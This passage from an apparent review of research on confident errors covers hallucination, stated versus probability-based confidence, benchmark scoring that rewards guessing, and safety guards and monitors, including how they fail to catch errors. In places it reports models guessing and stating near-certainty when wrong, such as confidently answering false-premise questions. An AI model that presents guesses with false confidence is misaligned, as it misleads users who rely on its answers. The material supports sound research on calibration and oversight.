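Confident errors are a small share of all answers. With realistic introductions, Mistral-7B got 4.9% of the known TriviaQA questions wrong, and about 18% of such errors had a token probability above the threshold. These figures imply that about 0.9% of answers to known questions were confident errors. The same calculation gives about 3.6% on Natural Questions. Even a rate of 1% would matter a great deal in a system that answers thousands of medical questions a day.

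These errors do not look random. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, 28% of the confident errors made under either the child or the Alice-and-Bob introduction were made under both. For randomly chosen errors, the overlap was 5%. Part of the difference could be because the model is highly confident on some questions whatever the introduction.

Six correct replies may not prove that a model knows a fact, so *HACK* also tries steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's activations to move them towards the pattern typical of correct answers. Steering supplies no new facts, so it should work mainly when the model already has the right answer. It corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions, compared with 5% to 7% on questions that the model had failed six times. The two kinds of error evidently differ, although steering left most of both uncorrected.

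### Remedies for the confident errors

The most common remedy is to have the model decline to answer when its confidence is low. Simhi and colleagues found that a substantial share of the errors on known questions remained, and that measuring confidence by the diversity of repeated answers worked worst. In *HACK*, confidence-based methods did well on errors in general but much worse on confident ones. This gap is partly a result of the test's design, which selects errors for their high confidence.

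Of all the remedies, prompts that ask the model to reflect on its answer did worst on the confident errors. Probes on the model's activations did almost as well on these errors as on others. Training a probe on extra examples of confident errors improved on existing methods by 1 to 5 percentage points. These probe results agree with the earlier finding that probes can detect some errors a model repeats every time.

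A second model might help too. When two models both knew the answers, the overlap between their errors was only 9% to 16%.

### Stated confidence in a model on people's devices

The experiments so far measure confidence from probabilities, which many products do not reveal. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the language model Apple offers app developers, which has about 3 billion parameters and runs on the user's device. Developers cannot see its token probabilities, so the simplest confidence signal available to them is the model's stated confidence.

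On 2,900 factual questions, Apple's model stated an average confidence of 98.8 out of 100. Its expected calibration error was 0.70, which implies that it was right about 29% of the time. Its stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.47. Three other models of similar size had AUROCs of 0.47 to 0.52, so the problem is not unique to Apple's model.

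The audit also included 110 questions with a false premise, such as one about a property of something that does not exist. Apple's model answered 69% of them confidently, compared with 7% to 26% for the other three models. It also refused to summarize 18% of a set of harmless texts, while the other models refused none, so its problem was not simply that it was too willing to answer.

Users would struggle to spot the errors from the wording. Pandey and colleagues trained a classifier on 15 visible features of the confident answers, including length, hedging and stated confidence. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROC 0.55). Most of the answers were short, however, so there was little wording to analyse.

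### Stated confidence in frontier models

Larger models can do better, but a test published in October 2026 suggests that their stated confidence can still be a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten answers to the question "What is happiness? Are you happy?", by writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The models had to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. The 17-year-old's answer is the most formal of the three, so a model that associates formal writing with age will misattribute it.

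Five of the models were at or near the frontier in mid-2026. Lee included GPT-4o, from 2024, as an older comparison. Random matching would give an accuracy of 33%. The accuracy and confidence figures in the table are for the plain version of the task, while the correlation between stated confidence and correctness uses combined results from four versions.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Correlation |
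|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0.02 |

Each model's stated confidence tended to be similar whether its answer was right or wrong. Stated confidence was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was correct. The least accurate model had the highest stated confidence, so comparing models by their confidence would also be misleading.

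A model can be well calibrated on average without being more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within about one percentage point of its accuracy, whereas GPT-4o, from the same company, had been overconfident by 60 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also sometimes declined to answer, which GPT-4o never did. But its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong, so a guard could not have used it to choose which answers to accept.

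With only three texts, the correlations mostly reflect which text each model was most confident about. Lee also chose texts in which the usual cue is misleading, and says the accuracy figures should not be taken as typical. The same models might give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones on a broad set of factual questions.

Neither Lee nor Pandey and colleagues measured how closely their questions resemble the models' training data. Trivia questions and essays about happiness are surely familiar kinds of text, but that does not show that any particular error occurred on an input close to the training data. Either way, the two studies are evidence that the confidence current products state can fail to match their correctness.

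### Signals that do better than stated confidence

Other signals from the same models can work much better. In the tests with films, songs and basketball players, token probability had an average AUROC of 0.84. Ni and colleagues also measured how often each signal correctly classified answers as right or wrong, using a single threshold chosen on other questions. Token probability classified 77% of answers correctly, and agreement among repeated answers about 77%. Asking the models whether they could answer the question classified only 63% correctly, so the models' probabilities contained information that their statements left out.

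Repeated sampling also worked for Apple's model, whose token probabilities are hidden. Pandey and colleagues had it answer each question five times and measured how much the answers agreed. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.75 on trivia and 0.79 on arithmetic word problems, compared with 0.53 and 0.52 for stated confidence on the same questions.

One guard accepts an answer only if the model's samples agree well enough. On 103 trivia questions, the model originally got about 44 (43%) right and 59 wrong. The guard accepted 29 answers (28%), of which 24 (83%) were right and 5 were wrong. It stopped most of the errors but also rejected nearly half of the right answers, and each question took five times as much computation.

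The guard worked because most of the model's errors varied from one sample to the next, even though its stated confidence was close to certainty every time. The five remaining errors are of a kind that repeated sampling cannot detect. On questions with a false premise, the guard cut confident answers from 75% to 3%, so the model was evidently fabricating a different answer each time.

The choice of confidence signal also determines which errors look confident. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) compared three signals on models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. The first uses the probabilities of the most likely tokens, and the second combines token probabilities with the model's internal activations. For the third, researchers restart the model ten times partway through its reasoning and count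 how often the next steps agree with the original.

For DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was 63% on problems from a mathematics competition and 6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The confidence signals fell much less:

| Signal | Competition mathematics | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
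| Token probabilities | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Probabilities and activations | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Agreement after restarting | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy | 63% | 6% |

None of these signals estimates the probability that the final answer is right, so a value of 0.7 with an accuracy of 6% is not in itself a calibration failure. The small size of the drop is more worrying, because a threshold that accepted most of the mathematics answers would probably also accept many of the wrong answers to the harder questions. Current frontier models score much higher than DeepSeek-R1-8B on Humanity's Last Exam.

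For each confidence signal, Gani and colleagues also examined the quarter of wrong answers with the highest confidence. Errors in competition mathematics were especially common in that quarter when they used token probabilities, and errors on legal questions were especially common when they restarted the model. This comparison does not measure how often confident errors occur, because every signal has a top quarter by definition. It does imply that a developer who tests a guard with only one signal could miss a group of errors that have high confidence under another.

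A cautious tone is not a reliable substitute for these signals. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long examples of reasoning. On graduate-level science questions, the reasoning version of Llama-3.1-8B wrote much more hesitantly. Another language model scored its decisiveness at 0.46, down from 0.80 for the ordinary version. But its internal confidence, measured by the signal that combines probabilities and activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89.

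### Why training and evaluation reward guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues offer a general explanation of why models give wrong answers instead of responding "I don't know". They argue that the causes lie in how models learn from text and how developers grade the answers.

Kalai and colleagues compare writing true statements with recognising them. Any language model can be used to classify statements by counting a statement as true when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. If the training data doesn't contain enough information to tell true statements from false ones, this classifier must make mistakes, and the model must write some false statements. They prove that the model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus some correction terms.

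Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. The share of facts that appear exactly once in a body of text is a classic estimate of the share that do not appear at all. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model can make such errors even about a famous person, if the text discusses that person at length but rarely mentions the relevant fact.

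This part explains why models make errors, but not why they are confident in them. A well-calibrated model that did not know a birthday would give each date of the year a probability of about 0.3%, so a guard could easily detect the guess.

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average, while declining to answer earns nothing. A developer who wants a high score should train the model to guess every time, however small p is.

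OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 shows that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. On SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered 24% of the questions correctly, got 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly, got 26% wrong and declined 52%. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. The newer model attempted about half as many questions (lower coverage), and 54% of its answers were wrong, compared with 76% of o4-mini's (lower risk).

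Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target t in the question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0

which is the same as p > t. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer costs three points. A model that is 80% sure gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 0.6.

Rewarding guesses does not necessarily make a model confident, since it could guess and still report a low probability. But training on right-or-wrong rewards can also distort the probabilities. Suppose a model estimates that three answers have a 40%, 30% and 30% chance of being correct. If it gives each answer that often, it is right 34% of the time (0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first, it is right 40% of the time, so the reward favours doing that. The model's output consistency then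 rises to 1 although its accuracy on such questions is only 40%, and neither token probability nor repeated sampling would show its uncertainty.

Measurements fit this account but do not prove it. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions before the final stages of training and 0.074 afterwards. Lee cites a 2026 analysis by Xie and colleagues, which found that training on examples tends to keep confidence calibrated, while training on rewards makes models overconfident. The instruction-trained Mistral-7B's higher confidence in its errors also fits this account.

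The guessing argument best explains errors on facts that a model has not learned. It explains errors on known questions less well, since the model that answered "Arctic fox" could already produce the right answer and did not need to guess.

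## Using a reliability score as a safety guard

A guard needs a threshold on its reliability score and a fallback for answers that score below it. The fallback might be a refusal, a slower but more accurate model, or a person. At any threshold, the guard can let errors through and block correct answers.

*BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a simple guard for chatbots that receive messages in Bangla. A classifier estimates the probability that a message is unsafe, and the guard refuses the message if this probability is at least 0.43. It sends any other message for review if the classifier's highest probability for any class is 0.55 or less, and allows the rest. The guard would therefore allow a message that the classifier considers 42% likely to be unsafe and 56% likely to be safe. An alternative refusal threshold of 0.35 would block that message, but it would also block more of the harmless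 messages.

The best threshold depends on the cost of an error relative to the cost of sending a case to a person. By the rule given earlier, it is 80% if an error costs five times as much. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applied such costs to classifiers that route support requests. For four trained classifiers, thresholds chosen on labelled data reduced the total cost. But in seven tests with prompted language models, a fixed break-even rule sent every request to a person, which prevented all automatic errors but made the classifier useless.

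### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure how a guard changes the behaviour of the whole system. They give each outcome a safety score and a mission score, which reflects progress on the system's task. They then average three differences over all inputs:

- Safety gain = safety with the guard − safety without it
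- Residual hazard = safety with a perfect model − safety with the guard
- Availability cost = mission score without the guard − mission score with it

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without a guard. In the simplest version, the harm is the same for every error and the same for every blocked correct answer. Safety gain is then the fraction of inputs that result in blocked errors, residual hazard is the fraction that result in accepted errors, and availability cost is the fraction that result in blocked correct answers.

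These measures can show that a guard is useless. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested two guards on a small CIFAR-10 network, using photographs, some with altered lighting. Both guards rejected images whose features looked unusual. The guard that used the network's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore blocked 23% of the errors (0.074 of 0.325) and 23% of the correct predictions (0.154 of 0.675), which is no better than rejecting images at random. The other guard used features from an autoencoder and blocked 57% of the errors and 45% of the correct predictions.

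A guard can also score well on single predictions and still work badly in the full system. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues tested a guard in a driving simulator where a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while smoke, sun flare and other faults disturbed the camera images. The guard stopped the car when the image contrast fell too low or when detected objects appeared implausibly from one frame to the next. It caught about three quarters of the detection errors when scored frame by frame, with an availability cost of only 0.065. Without the guard, eight accidents occurred in 53 runs. The guard prevented about four of them, but it cut the time the car spent driving by 80%. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of a run, so even a low rate of false alarms per frame ended most trips early.

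Blocking a correct answer can even be dangerous. Another test used a drone that had lost its position and had to choose a place to land. The guard rejected landing zones that seemed to contain roads or buildings, and if no zone was left, the drone opened a parachute wherever it was. The guard removed about 80% of the hazard when scored on individual zones, but only about a third when scored on where the drone finally landed, because rejecting a good zone sometimes left only worse options.

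### A worked example

Imagine a model that receives 100,000 inputs. Of these, 98,000 are near its training data, and it gets 5% of them wrong. The other 2,000 are far away, and it gets 60% of them wrong. That makes 4,900 errors near the training data and 1,200 far from it.

A perfect distance guard rejects all 2,000 distant inputs. A second guard rejects these inputs and the 9,800 nearby inputs with the lowest confidence, which include 60% of the errors on nearby inputs.

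| | No guard | Distance only | Distance and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 100,000 | 98,000 | 88,200 |
| Errors accepted | 6,100 | 4,900 | 1,960 |
| Error rate among accepted answers | 6.1% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Correct answers blocked | 0 | 800 | 7,660 |
| Safety gain | 0 | 0.012 | 0.041 |
| Residual hazard | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| Availability cost | 0 | 0.008 | 0.077 |

Even though the distance guard works perfectly, it removes only a fifth of the errors, because the model makes most of its errors on inputs close to its training data, which are most of the inputs it receives. Adding the confidence score removes another 2,940 errors but sends 9,800 more cases to the fallback. If the fallback is a person who handles each case correctly at a cost of 1, adding the confidence score lowers the total cost when an error costs more than about 3.3 (9,800/2,940). With an error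 cost of 5, the total cost is 30,500 without a guard, 26,500 with the distance guard and 21,600 with both scores. With an error cost of 3, the distance guard alone has the lowest total cost.

The 1,960 remaining errors all have high confidence and lie near the training data. A second model can help catch errors that come from the first model's own quirks, since separately trained language models often make different errors, as the earlier experiments found. If it also caught 60% of errors, independently of the first guard, only 784 would remain. But a second model trained on the same data has learned the same wrong labels and misleading patterns. If those caused the 1,960 errors, it could repeat them all. Agreement between the two models is therefore weak evidence against an error that comes from their shared data.

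A second pass by the same model may add nothing. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (2026) had a language model decide which papers belonged in eight reviews of drug research. Hedging in the model's answers triggered a second pass for 6.5% to 32.7% of the papers, depending on the review, but the model never changed its first decision.

### Guards that use more than distance

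Distance alone misses most of the errors, so researchers have tried giving guards information about where the model succeeds and fails. The simplest change is to leave the model's known mistakes out of the guard's training data. Outside-the-Box, the guard that draws a box around the feature values of the training images, normally includes every image. Guérin and colleagues noticed that one of their CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and that the features of these images were often outliers. The most extreme values set the edges of the box, so a few outliers can make it much larger.

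Fitting the box only to correctly classified images slightly raised the average share of errors that the guard caught, from 0.75 to 0.77. Precision, the share of rejected predictions that were wrong, stayed at 0.68 after rounding, although it was slightly worse in a statistical test. Like other methods based on training errors, this one can't help when a network fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, because the network then makes no training errors.

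*SENA* (Ferreira, Guerin and colleagues, 2023) uses misclassified training images, instead of discarding them, to set a threshold for rejecting predictions. For each class, it records the network's activations and keeps the most typical of the correctly classified images. It then measures the distances among these images and from them to the misclassified images of the same class. The two sets of distances overlap, and the threshold is the mean plus one standard deviation of the distances in the overlap. SENA rejects the prediction for a new image if the image's average distance to the typical correct images exceeds the threshold. Because the misclassified images affect only the threshold, SENA does not check whether a new image closely resembles a known error.

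Across 16 tests with new classes, SENA and Outside-the-Box had the same average rank (1.5) among five guards. Across 16 tests with altered images, SENA's average rank was worse (2.5 against 1.6). Ferreira and colleagues also found that some misclassified training images were closer, in their activations, to correctly classified images than some correctly classified images were to each other, so no distance threshold can separate these errors from correct predictions.

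Han, Leeuwenburg and Murphy (2024), in *Site-specific Deterministic Temperature and Humidity Forecasts with Explainable and Reliable Machine Learning*, put Saria and Subbaswamy's two principles into practice. Their models adjust forecasts of temperature and dew point for 11 places in Australia, and they retrain the models each week on the previous nine weeks. Three checks run on every forecast for the coming day:

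- The range check flags a forecast if its most important input is outside the range of the training data.
- The group check flags a forecast if it belongs to a group of conditions in which the model's training error was at least twice the average.
- The local-fit check finds the three most similar training examples and flags the forecast if the model's average error on them is at least twice the 90th percentile of all training errors.

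The range check worked well in March 2023, when the dew point at one airport fell lower than at any time in the training period and the model's forecast was much too high. But such cases made up only about 0.5% of the data. Together, the three checks flagged 5% to 10% of forecasts, whose root-mean-square error was 1.1 to 1.5 times the average for the site. Customers can use the checks to decide when to consult another forecast, but even at the upper end of both ranges, the flagged forecasts account for less than a quarter of the total squared error (0.10 × 1.5² = 0.225).

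### Using two scores together

A guard can require an input to pass a threshold on both confidence and distance, because the two catch different errors. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by combining softmax confidence with many detectors of unusual inputs. The test sets mixed ordinary images with images of new classes, which either resembled the familiar classes or looked very different. The table shows AURC multiplied by 1,000, where lower is better, for softmax confidence alone and combined with the best second score for each test.

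| Test images | Confidence alone | With the best second score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and similar new classes | 202.6 | 196.5 | 3% |
| CIFAR-100 and very different new classes | 368.1 | 313.1 | 15% |
| ImageNet and similar new classes | 241.4 | 226.2 | 6% |
| ImageNet and very different new classes | 98.2 | 77.3 | 21% |

The second score helped much less when the new classes resembled the familiar ones. In that case, a better classifier helped more than the second score did. A training method that raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77.3% to 81.7% also lowered the AURC of confidence alone from about 202 to 173.

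Two scores can never do worse than one in this comparison, because it uses the best pair of thresholds for the test images, and one threshold can always be set so low that it rejects nothing. A developer has to choose thresholds before seeing the inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues simulated this by choosing thresholds on one set of new classes and testing them on another. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted predictions that are right with the share of ordinary images that the guard accepts and the classifier gets right. It was 24.4 out of 100 for confidence, 24.9 for the other score and 26.0 for both. The combination would have reached 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the test images, so the loss from poorly chosen thresholds was several times the 1.6 points gained by adding the second score to confidence.

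### Learning from recent labelled cases

The audit model of Zhou and colleagues can use confidence, similarity to the training data and disagreement between models as inputs. It must be trained on labelled cases from the population that the classifier now serves, which may differ from the population in the classifier's original training data.

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on tissue images, 90% of them from the hospital that supplied the classifier's training data and 10% from another. Ordinary conformal prediction reached its target of 90% coverage overall but fell well short on images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions had higher coverage on those images, with prediction sets of about the same average size. The researchers measured reliability by the classifier's accuracy on each image's 50 nearest neighbours, so a misclassified image surrounded by easy ones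 would have counted as reliable.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the audit model is wrong. For a group defined by the classifier's true reliability, coverage is at least

1 − α − (1 + α) · m / p

where 1 − α is the target coverage, p is the group's share of the inputs, and m is the share of all inputs that the audit model puts on the wrong side of the group's boundary. With a target of 90% and a group that makes up 10% of inputs, misplacing 1% of inputs lowers the guaranteed coverage to 79%. Misplacing 5% lowers it to 35%. Actual coverage may be much higher, but a developer could not rely on that without testing it.

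The coverage of prediction sets also differs from the error rate of a guard. Suppose there are two classes and the guard accepts an answer only when the prediction set contains a single class. With 90% coverage, 10% of the sets miss the correct class. If 20% of the sets contain both classes and the rest contain one, all the misses fall among the 80% that the guard accepts. The error rate among accepted answers is then 10/80, or 12.5%.

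Other methods directly control the error rate among accepted answers. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) looks for the threshold that accepts the most answers while keeping their error rate below a chosen limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set thresholds for language models that grade other models' answers. If a grader is uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still uncertain, the case goes to a person. The study did not include the human review, so it does not show how well the complete system would work. Like marginal coverage, these limits hold only on average.

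### Comparing batches with the training data

SafeML is a family of methods for checking whether the inputs to a model in use, taken as a whole, still look like the training data. *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) describes how to set it up. The monitor collects a batch of recent inputs and compares each feature's distribution in the batch with its distribution in the training data. One of its measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, is the largest gap between the share of batch values and the share of training values that lie below the same level. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the system can collect more data or hand control to a person.

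The batch has to be large enough for a meaningful comparison. In a driving simulator, Farhad and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise safe, moderate and dangerous driving. They calculated that they needed 91 samples and used 120 frames, or four seconds of driving, to leave a margin. Misclassified frames were much further from the training data than correctly classified ones, with average Kolmogorov–Smirnov distances of 0.083 and 0.019 for one classifier. However, this comparison requires separating the misclassified frames from the correctly classified ones, which nobody could do while the system was running.

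The tests of whole batches also used extreme cases. A batch counted as wrong only if the classifier got all 120 frames wrong, and as right if it got at least 80% of them right, so a "right" batch could contain 24 errors. SafeML separated the two kinds reasonably well for moderate driving but much less well for dangerous driving. A batch with 5% errors, as in the worked example, would count as right, and it may look entirely normal if the misclassified inputs lie near the training data. SafeML is therefore useful for detecting that conditions have changed, but a normal result doesn't show that any single prediction is correct.

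A later variant tests single images. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, use it for vehicles that follow each other closely and read speed limits from traffic signs. For each of an image's three colour channels, they estimate the probability that an image from the training data would have a distance at least as large. If any of the three probabilities is 0.01 or lower, the system treats the reading as unreliable and switches to a simpler form of cruise control. This removes the need for a batch, but the score still measures only similarity, so a misread sign with ordinary colours would pass.

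### Classifiers that screen chatbot content

Many chatbots rely on a second model that classifies messages and replies as harmful or harmless. Developers often call these classifiers guard models, but here "guard" means a rule for deciding whether to trust a classifier's output. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examined whether guard models' confidence is calibrated, and several studies from 2026 report large differences between models.

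*Safety-Flag* (2026) measured the confidence of language models used as moderators. When confidence was computed from token probabilities, the expected calibration error ranged from 0.127 for OLMo-2-7B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B. Confidence that the models stated on a scale from 1 to 10 was better calibrated for every model, but better calibration does not imply better ranking.

The averages also hid opposite weaknesses in Llama and OLMo. Llama's calibration error was only 0.030 on harmful content but 0.730 on harmless content, because it flagged too much. A classifier that called every message harmful with 97% confidence would show the same pattern, with an error of 0.03 on harmful messages and 0.97 on harmless ones. OLMo had the lowest overall calibration error of the ranked models but missed the largest share of harmful content, so a developer who chose a moderator by calibration alone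 would have picked the one that let the most harmful content through.

Accurate classifiers can have unreliable confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) introduces a moderation classifier, LLaDA-Guard, and compares it with others on benchmarks held out from training. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, 0.0875. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also reports the share of all test cases that received a wrong verdict with confidence above 90%, which was substantially higher for Qwen3Guard than for LLaDA-Guard. This share measures confident errors at a threshold of 0.9, so it is more informative about a guard's likely failures than the average calibration error is.

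When a classifier reasons before giving a verdict, its confidence score can become useless. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compares a classifier that outputs only a label with one that first writes out its reasoning. Dividing the label-only classifier's logits by a constant reduced its calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5%. For the reasoning classifier, 99.8% of the scores were at zero or one, probably because the written reasoning had already settled the verdict. This left almost no room to adjust the threshold. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of harmless content, the reasoning classifier kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful content.

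A separate model can supply the missing reliability score. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trains models to predict whether a moderation classifier's verdict is right. Using one of these models, a guard could accept about 36% of Qwen3Guard's verdicts, with an error rate of 10% among those it accepts. Out of 1,000 verdicts, it would accept about 360, of which about 36 would be wrong, and the other 640 or so would need another check. These figures combine 13 datasets, so the error rate on any one of them could be higher or lower.

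### Evidence a guard needs before use

Standards and official guidance already touch on reliability scores. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that DIN SPEC 92005, a German document on measuring uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, though citing it does not oblige anyone to use it. The OECD principles for chemical models ask developers to define an applicability domain. A developer could satisfy that principle with a distance limit alone, but this would leave 4,900 of the 6,100 errors in the worked example.

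A more direct test of a guard uses labelled errors from inside the training region. These errors are rare, so finding them requires labelling many ordinary inputs, whereas images from new classes are easy to collect in any number. In the worked example, labelling 1,000 nearby inputs would reveal about 50 errors. If the guard caught 30 of them, the estimated share of errors caught would be 60%, with a margin of about 14 percentage points either way. The true risk among accepted answers could then be between about 1.5% and 3%.

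The developer should also measure the risk at the threshold the guard will use, because AUROC and AURC average over thresholds that nobody will choose. The developer must fix the threshold before the final test. In the study of support requests, thresholds that lowered the cost on the data used to choose them usually also lowered it on new data, but in one case the cost rose slightly.

The developer also needs the risk for each subgroup. In the worked example, a group with 2,000 of the accepted answers and 400 of the errors would have a risk of 20%, even though the overall risk is 2.2%. If the guard's fallback is a person, the developer should include that person's mistakes and delays in the test, because the driving and landing experiments show how much the fallback can change the result.

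Confident errors are among the cases the guard accepts, but people will naturally check the cases it rejects. Finding these errors requires labelling a random sample of accepted answers. A sample of 500 from the worked example would contain about 11 errors, enough to place the overall risk between roughly 1% and 4%. It would contain only about 11 answers from the group with the 20% risk, so small groups need separate, larger samples. The people who label the sample should use independent evidence, such as a laboratory result or an original document. If they take their answers from the same source as the training labels, they will repeat its mistakes and count the model's errors as correct.
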